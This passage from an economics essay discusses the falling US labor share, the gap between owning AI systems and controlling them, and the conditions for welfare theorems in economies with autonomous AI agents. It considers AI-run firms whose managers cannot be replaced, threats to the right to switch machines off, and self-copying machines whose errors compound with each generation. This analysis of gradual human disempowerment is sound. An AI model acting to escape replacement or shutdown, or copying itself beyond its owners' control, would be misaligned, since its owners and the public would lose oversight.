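Recent American figures might look like the start of this process. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also shows a record low, using a different measure.

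Most of the decline in the US labor share came before today's AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. It then fell unusually fast, to 52.8% in the next quarter, but one quarter of data is not enough to tell whether AI caused the drop. These figures cast doubt on the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe, at least for the United States since 2000.

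A lower labor share of income does not mean lower pay, because the share can fall when profits grow faster than wages, as International Business Times notes they have. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech that considers both possibilities, Governor Barr (2026) said that AI might make workers more productive, with lower- and middle-income workers benefiting the most.

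The labour share measures where income comes from, not how it is spent. It could fall to zero without any machine demand if all profits went to pensioners who spent them on groceries. It could also stay high while machine demand grew, if workers put all their wages into funds that bought only robots. A better test would be to trace how much spending on machines eventually leads to something people use. A data centre used to answer people's questions would count as serving human demand, but one used only to design chips for more data centres might not.

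Most people live on their wages and own few shares, so when the labour share falls and more income goes to profits, the people who own the most gain influence over what firms produce. Firms might be competing mainly for the business of a small number of shareholders long before machines become the main customers.

### Owning machines and controlling them

A machine's owners are legally entitled to take its profits and decide what it does, but they may only be able to take the profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. Owners who cannot judge a system's decisions have to rely on its results, and the most visible result is the value of their shares.

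That value may be a poor guide to what the owner will ever consume. A fund that reinvests everything for 50 years to pay larger pensions later looks the same during those years as a fund that will never pay anyone. Shareholders can demand dividends sooner, and this gives them real power as long as they can vote to replace the managers and a court will enforce the vote. They lose that power if the managers are AI systems that nobody knows how to replace.

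Courts also depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. Such a state could seize shares or stop protecting their owners. This is a political prediction, not a result about markets, and a state might protect owners for other reasons, such as the need to win elections. Still, the ownership reply assumes that people will keep the political power to enforce their property rights.

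Alexander hoped governments or charities would give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. This would address the worry about concentrated wealth, and he thought it would be "a really good outcome", at least temporarily. But he also expected people would struggle to stop automated companies from doing harm. Even generous dividends would not give citizens control over how companies spend the rest of their money.

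### What the welfare theorem would need

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what the first welfare theorem would need to hold in an economy with autonomous AI systems. The original theorem distinguishes people, who make choices and whose welfare counts, from tools, for which neither is true. An AI agent can make choices without having welfare that counts, so the theorem no longer covers every case.

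Perrier proves a version of the theorem that holds under seven conditions. Two carry over from the original: buyers and sellers take prices as given and make the best choice they can afford, and people always want a little more of something. The other five are new or much stricter. Someone must settle in advance whose welfare counts. The market or the law must cover every right that affects people's welfare, such as the right to refuse. An AI agent must choose what is best for the person it serves, or pay a charge that makes it do so. Anyone who manipulates other people's beliefs or wants must pay for it or face rules that govern it. Buyers must be able to verify where a product came from, how good it is, who is liable for it, and whether any AI involved does what it should.

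The first condition determines whether machine demand is wasteful. If AI systems are tools, no one benefits from an economy that makes only machines. If some of them have welfare of their own, their purchases might count as consumption too. The theorem doesn't determine which is true, and the same economy can be efficient or inefficient depending on the answer. Perrier takes no position on whether any current AI system has welfare, and notes that a system can be powerful in a market without having welfare.

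In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, which concerns redistribution, Perrier (2026) points out that there may be some rights that no amount of goods could replace. If the right to switch a machine off is one of them, giving people shares would not be enough. A government would have to protect that right directly, because a larger dividend would not make up for losing it.

The model of self-copying machines fails the last of the seven conditions, since buyers cannot fully verify a machine's software. In this model, even nearly meeting the condition may not be enough. Perrier calculates that when an AI agent buys for someone, a small error does limited damage. If the agent misjudges every affordable choice by at most $10, its owner loses at most $20 on a single choice, because the worst it can do is overrate a bad choice by $10 and underrate the best one by $10. A machine that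 makes 1% too many copies also costs its owner little, but its copies make 1% too many as well, so the excess grows with each generation.
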